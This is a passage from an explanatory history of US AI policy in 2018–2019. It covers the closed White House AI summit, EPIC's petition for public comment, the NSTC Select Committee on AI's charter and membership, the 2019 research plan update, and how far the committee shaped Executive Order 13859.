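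Kratsios wrote in an email to the National Science Foundation that the summit had been "well received by industry and academia". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, obtained the email through a freedom of information request and noted that Kratsios did not mention the absence of the public.

### The dispute over closed doors

OSTP held public workshops on AI and invited written comments in 2016, but did neither before the 2018 summit. The Select Committee's first meeting, that June, was also closed to the public. EPIC objected in *White House Organizes Secret Meeting on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and asked for the records of how the committee was formed.

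EPIC then organised a petition with the policy arm of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists. They asked OSTP to publish a request for information on national AI policy, as it had done in 2016. According to ACM SIGAI's *White House OSTP Petition* (2018), about 75 people had signed by 3 July, and the organisers hoped for 100. MeriTalk reported that the letter went to OSTP on 4 July with the support of six organisations and more than 80 individuals. The American Association for the Advancement of Science was one of the six.

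The petitioners wanted OSTP to ask the public six questions:

1. What harm could AI do, and how does anyone deal with those risks now?
2. Which laws apply to AI, and are they good enough?
3. How could companies and agencies be more open about their use of AI?
4. Which technical measures would increase the benefits and reduce the risks?
5. What have other countries learned?
6. Which future trends matter for the debate?

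Their main evidence was OSTP's summary of the summit, which does not contain the words "accountability", "transparency", "ethics" or "fairness" and mentions privacy only in the assurance about opening government data. In a letter to the Senate committee considering Droegemeier's nomination, EPIC (2018) added that the Select Committee's charter named only the private sector as a source of outside advice. It wanted senators to ask him how he would let the public take part.

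The missing words show what OSTP chose to publish, which may not be everything attendees discussed. GeekWire listed privacy among the agenda topics, because of the recent scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data. The White House released the speech, a summary and the committee's charter, so EPIC exaggerated when it called the summit a "secret meeting". The stronger complaint was about who was invited. People with a commercial interest in AI could make their case to senior officials in person, but people worried about its effects on them had no formal way to reply.

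On 26 September 2018 the government asked for public comments in the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2018). The NITRD coordination office issued the notice on behalf of the Select Committee and accepted comments of up to ten pages until 26 October. EPIC reported the notice under a headline that began "Following EPIC Petition" and described it as a request for comment on US AI policy.

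The notice requested comments only on whether the government should revise the 2016 research plan, and if so how. A law firm's summary, *National Science Foundation Seeks Comments on Artificial Intelligence* (Hall, Brennan and colleagues, 2018), also began by calling it a request about US policy, but then explained its narrower scope. The public could comment on research into ethics or safety, because the plan had a strategy for each, but the notice did not request comments on whether existing laws were adequate or how companies should disclose their use of AI.

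It is unclear how much the petition contributed even to this. According to the updated research plan, the administration ordered the revision in August 2018, a month after the petition arrived, which fits EPIC's account. But on 27 June, a week before the petition, OSTP and the Select Committee had approved the working group that later drafted the update. An agency revising a public research plan also has good reason to ask researchers for their views. The petition may have made it harder to revise the plan without public comment, but it probably did not cause the revision.

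EPIC's view of the result was inconsistent. In a March 2019 entry in its running log, *White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, EPIC wrote that it had "successfully" petitioned for public input into the committee's work, but also complained that the White House's new AI website still gave the public no opportunity to contribute.

Some of the missing subjects came back in the comments. The updated plan, which the White House published in June 2019 after Trump had signed Executive Order 13859 that February, listed fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency among the comments' common themes.

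## What did the Select Committee do, and how much of its work reached the 2019 order?

The Select Committee was OSTP's idea, according to remarks by Kratsios reported by Defense One. He announced it at the summit on 10 May 2018, and the White House chartered it the same day. An undated page on the Biden White House's archived website puts its creation in June, probably because the members first met on 27 June. EPIC wrongly dated that first meeting to May.

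### The charter and the members

The committee's purpose was to make federal AI research more effective and productive, and so to keep the United States in the lead. In the charter, the National Science and Technology Council gave it five functions:

1. Help agencies plan and coordinate their AI research.
2. Advise the NSTC on priorities that agencies share, including research critical to national security.
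3. Encourage agency programs, including partnerships with universities and companies, that strengthen the economy and create jobs.
4. Find ways to improve federal datasets, and to give outside researchers more access to federal data and computing.
5. Work with other NSTC committees and help get reports through the council's clearance process.

These are all forms of advice, planning or encouragement, and the committee had no money of its own. The charter contains nothing about regulation, ethics or safety, which the 2016 reports had covered.

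Kratsios of OSTP, NSF director France Córdova, and Steven Walker, director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), co-chaired the committee. The other agency members were the under secretaries responsible for research at the Defense Department, science at the Energy Department and standards at the Commerce Department, and the director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Agency (IARPA). The National Security Council, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the federal chief information officer's office also had seats.

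The Select Committee was much more senior than the MLAI Subcommittee of 2016. NIST's director, Walter Copan, sat on the Select Committee, while a senior scientist from NIST had co-chaired the subcommittee. Members at Copan's level ran large research programs and could act on what they agreed.

About 20 departments and agencies had sat on the subcommittee, but the Select Committee's agency members came from only five: Commerce, Defense, Energy, the NSF and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Justice, Labor and Education, which Garris listed as subcommittee members in 2017, had no seat. Their absence mattered because the committee's subjects included the AI workforce and biometric identification, which covers face recognition. The co-chairs could add other departments if they saw a need.

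The charter allowed the committee to take occasional advice from "private-sector groups" within the limits of the federal law on advisory committees. EPIC had objected to this wording, but the National Science and Technology Council explained in a later charter for all its committees that "private sector" generally means anyone outside the federal government, including universities, non-governmental organisations and individual citizens. The committee could therefore consult the people EPIC had in mind, but did not have to.

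The charter's end date was 31 December 2020.

### How the committee's decisions reached the agencies

At the first meeting, on 27 June, members shared information about current projects, such as the Energy Department's new Summit supercomputer and a research partnership between DARPA and the NSF. They also set up two levels of staff work below the committee. The National Science and Technology Council described how the three levels were related in its 2019 update of the research plan.

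The Select Committee sets the direction and advises the White House on priorities. The revived MLAI Subcommittee, made up of senior officials who control AI research budgets, carries out the committee's instructions. It also manages the research plan and handles policy questions on subjects such as testing, standards and education. Under the subcommittee, a new NITRD working group of program managers and technical experts coordinates the research and reports total government spending on it.

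The working group was the body that the 2016 research plan had identified as missing, and it reported to both the MLAI Subcommittee and NITRD. NITRD named Henry Kautz of the NSF and Jeff Alstott of IARPA as the group's co-chairs.

Some departments missing from the Select Committee sat on the subcommittee below it. The NSTC's later charter lists 15 departments and agencies on the revived subcommittee, including Education and Justice. Labor was still not included, although it sat on a separate NSTC committee for science education. The subcommittee had also lost five of its seven White House offices, including the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Economic Council. The charter is undated and gives terms ending in 2021 and 2022, so the membership may have been different in 2018.

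One of the subcommittee's original jobs was to watch for milestones on the way to general AI. The 2019 description of its duties does not mention this, though such a short description could easily omit a minor task. The subcommittee's duties in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) again include watching for "important technology milestones" in government, in companies and abroad.

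### The people who stayed

Jason Matheny and Lynne Parker had led the task force that wrote the 2016 research plan. Matheny still ran IARPA in 2018, which gave him a seat on the Select Committee. James Kurose, OSTP's assistant director for AI, became one of the four leaders of the revived MLAI Subcommittee.

Parker had left the government for the University of Tennessee, where she was interim dean of engineering. She joined OSTP in August 2018, according to Reilly's Fortune article *White House A.I. director says U.S. should model Europe's approach to regulation* (2021). That month, the administration ordered a revision of the plan she had helped write. By April 2019 she held Kurose's former title, according to *On the Front Lines of the White House AI Initiative* (2019), an interview for the SC19 supercomputing conference.

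The continuity extended to lower levels as well. Kautz, the working group's co-chair, held the same NSF post that Parker had held in 2016. Faisal D'Souza of the NITRD coordination office was technical coordinator for the 2016 task force and did the same job for the working group in 2023.

Nearly all of these people came from research agencies, while the political appointees who had led work on the policy report left with Obama. Shared staff do not prove that the new administration adopted the old ideas, and the text of the updated plan is much better evidence.

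### The November meeting and the updated research plan

The Select Committee's second meeting, on 30 November 2018, began with officials describing recent work at their agencies, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). DARPA had started AI Next, a $2 billion research campaign, and the Energy Department had the world's two fastest supercomputers. The committee could claim little credit for these projects. Summit, one of the two supercomputers, was already on the agenda at its first meeting.

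The committee itself worked on the 2016 research plan. Members reviewed a summary of the public comments and discussed how to use them, then considered how to track whether agencies were carrying out the plan. They instructed the MLAI Subcommittee and the working group, which was to write the new draft and develop the tracking method.

Kratsios signed the cover letter to the finished update on 21 June 2019, four months after the order. The update keeps the seven 2016 strategies and adds an eighth, on the government's partnerships with companies, universities and allies. It reprints most of the 2016 text word for word, with the new material in shaded boxes above it. In the introduction, the National Science and Technology Council calls the Obama-era work "prescient".

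The NSTC said that no commenter had asked it to drop a strategy and that many had wanted closer work with the private sector. The responses are modest support, since there were fewer than 50 and many came from researchers and organisations that stood to gain from more federal research. They also don't fully explain the eighth strategy, because partnerships with universities and industry were already in the committee's charter four months before the NITRD office asked for comments.

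So the Trump administration continued Obama's approach to research almost unchanged. The update isn't evidence of similar continuity on other subjects, because the NSTC deliberately left policy and regulation out of it.

### Who wrote the order?

Trump signed the order on 11 February 2019, six days after his State of the Union address. Kratsios later cited the address as a sign of the president's interest in AI, although Trump had referred only to "industries of the future" and had not mentioned AI by name.

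Parker is the only person identified as a drafter in an official-looking source. According to her speaker biography for SC19, she "helped lead the development" of the order. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, but the claim fits her job and the dates. "Helped lead" implies that others led the work with her, but the biography does not name them.

There is no direct evidence that the committee wrote or approved the text of the 2019 order. Neither OSTP's account of the November meeting nor Defense One's report of the June meeting mentions an executive order. The members may still have discussed one, since the White House had good reason to keep a draft private. The clearest connection is OSTP, whose staff ran the committee and also worked on the order.

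In June 2019 slides for the Trump Administration, Parker wrote that the summit had "defined key directions reflected in AI EO" (the executive order). This is true of some of the order, but OSTP's summary of the summit does not mention two of the order's main subjects.

### What was new in the order

The order has six main subjects. The table compares them with the Select Committee's charter, Kratsios's speech and the 2016 reports.

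| Subject of the order | Charter, May 2018 | Kratsios's speech, May 2018 | 2016 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to federal data and computing | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly data |
| Workforce | Briefly | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance on regulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Technical standards | No | No | Yes |
| Protection from foreign acquisition | No | No | No |

**Research funding.** The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) requires agencies that fund AI research to make it a budget priority from fiscal 2020 onwards. Each year they must tell OMB and OSTP how they plan to do so. Within 90 days of receiving their money from Congress, they must also list the programs involved and estimate the spending on each. Both reports go through NITRD. This reporting was an advance on 2018, when the administration's figures for AI spending did not agree. But the order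 sets no minimum for spending, and each agency budgets whatever amount is "appropriate".

The 2019 order requires agencies to review their data and models to see what they could open to outside researchers. OMB must ask the public which data they want, and six departments and agencies must give AI more time on their high-performance computers. This part of the order is close to the charter in both substance and wording. The charter refers to access for the "non-Federal AI R&D community", and the order refers to the "non-Federal AI research community".

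Under the 2019 order's workforce provisions, agencies that award education grants must consider AI a priority in their existing fellowship and training programs, with preference for American citizens. These provisions are narrower than the proposals in the 2016 jobs report and Kratsios's speech, which both also called for help for displaced workers. The order mostly concerns people who will build or use AI and offers little to those who lose their jobs to it.

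The order gave OMB 180 days to issue a memo telling agencies how to approach regulating AI, including ways to reduce barriers to its use. Reducing barriers had been Kratsios's theme at the summit. The order also requires agencies to protect civil liberties and privacy, and OMB to publish a draft of the memo for public comment. These requirements addressed some of the complaints about the summit, but the order does not contain the words "fairness", "ethics", "accountability" or "transparency", or any close variant.

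**Technical standards.** The order also gave NIST 180 days to plan the government's part in developing standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI systems. Standards were one of the seven strategies in the 2016 research plan. Garris, a NIST scientist, had argued in his 2017 slides that a lack of trust was one of the main obstacles to benefiting from AI, and had presented building trust as his agency's work. The topic of standards most likely came from NIST and the 2016 plan, since it is in neither the charter nor the speech.

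**Foreign acquisition.** The order gave the president's national security adviser 120 days to organise a plan to protect America's advantage in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The plan could be secret, and it rested on a separate memorandum that Trump signed the same day. None of the earlier AI documents in the table proposed anything like it, but Congress had already acted on the same concern in August 2018, when it widened the government's powers to review foreign investment in sensitive technologies. The choice of the national security adviser suggests that this part of the order came from the security staff rather than the Select Committee's researchers.

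Three of the order's six main subjects were in the committee's charter. But all three were also in the 2016 reports, so the charter may only have repeated them.

### The committee's place in the order

The order made the Select Committee responsible for coordinating the whole American AI Initiative. Its co-chairs were to decide which agencies had to carry out the order's actions. The committee also received several tasks of its own:

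- within 90 days, investigate with OMB what was keeping researchers from using federal data
- within 90 days, send recommendations on AI education and the workforce to the NSTC's science education committee
- within 180 days, report to the president on how federally funded researchers could make better use of cloud computing
- every year, receive agencies' plans for giving AI priority in fellowships and training

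These tasks closely match the charter, which already covered the committee's firm duties on data, computing and the workforce. NIST had to consult the committee on technical standards only "as needed". The committee had no specific role in the memo on regulation or the plan against foreign acquisition, and agencies sent their spending figures to OMB and OSTP. The order was evidently written with the committee's existing functions in mind, which is the best evidence that the committee's design, though not necessarily its meetings, influenced the text.

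The order also gave the committee a presidential instruction to the agencies, which the NSTC could not provide. This did not guarantee prompt action. OMB's request for the public's views on federal data was due by 12 May 2019, but Parker's June slides listed it as "forthcoming".

In January 2021, after Congress had passed the National AI Initiative Act, the White House announced that it was expanding the committee and making it permanent as the senior body overseeing the initiative. Under the law's text on govinfo, the director of OSTP co-chairs the committee with an official from Commerce, the NSF or Energy in annual rotation, so DARPA no longer shares the chair. The committee was still in the U.S. Code (2024). Kratsios became OSTP's director in March 2025 and still held the post in July 2026, according to the House Science Committee (2026), so he is by law a co-chair of the committee he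 announced in 2018.
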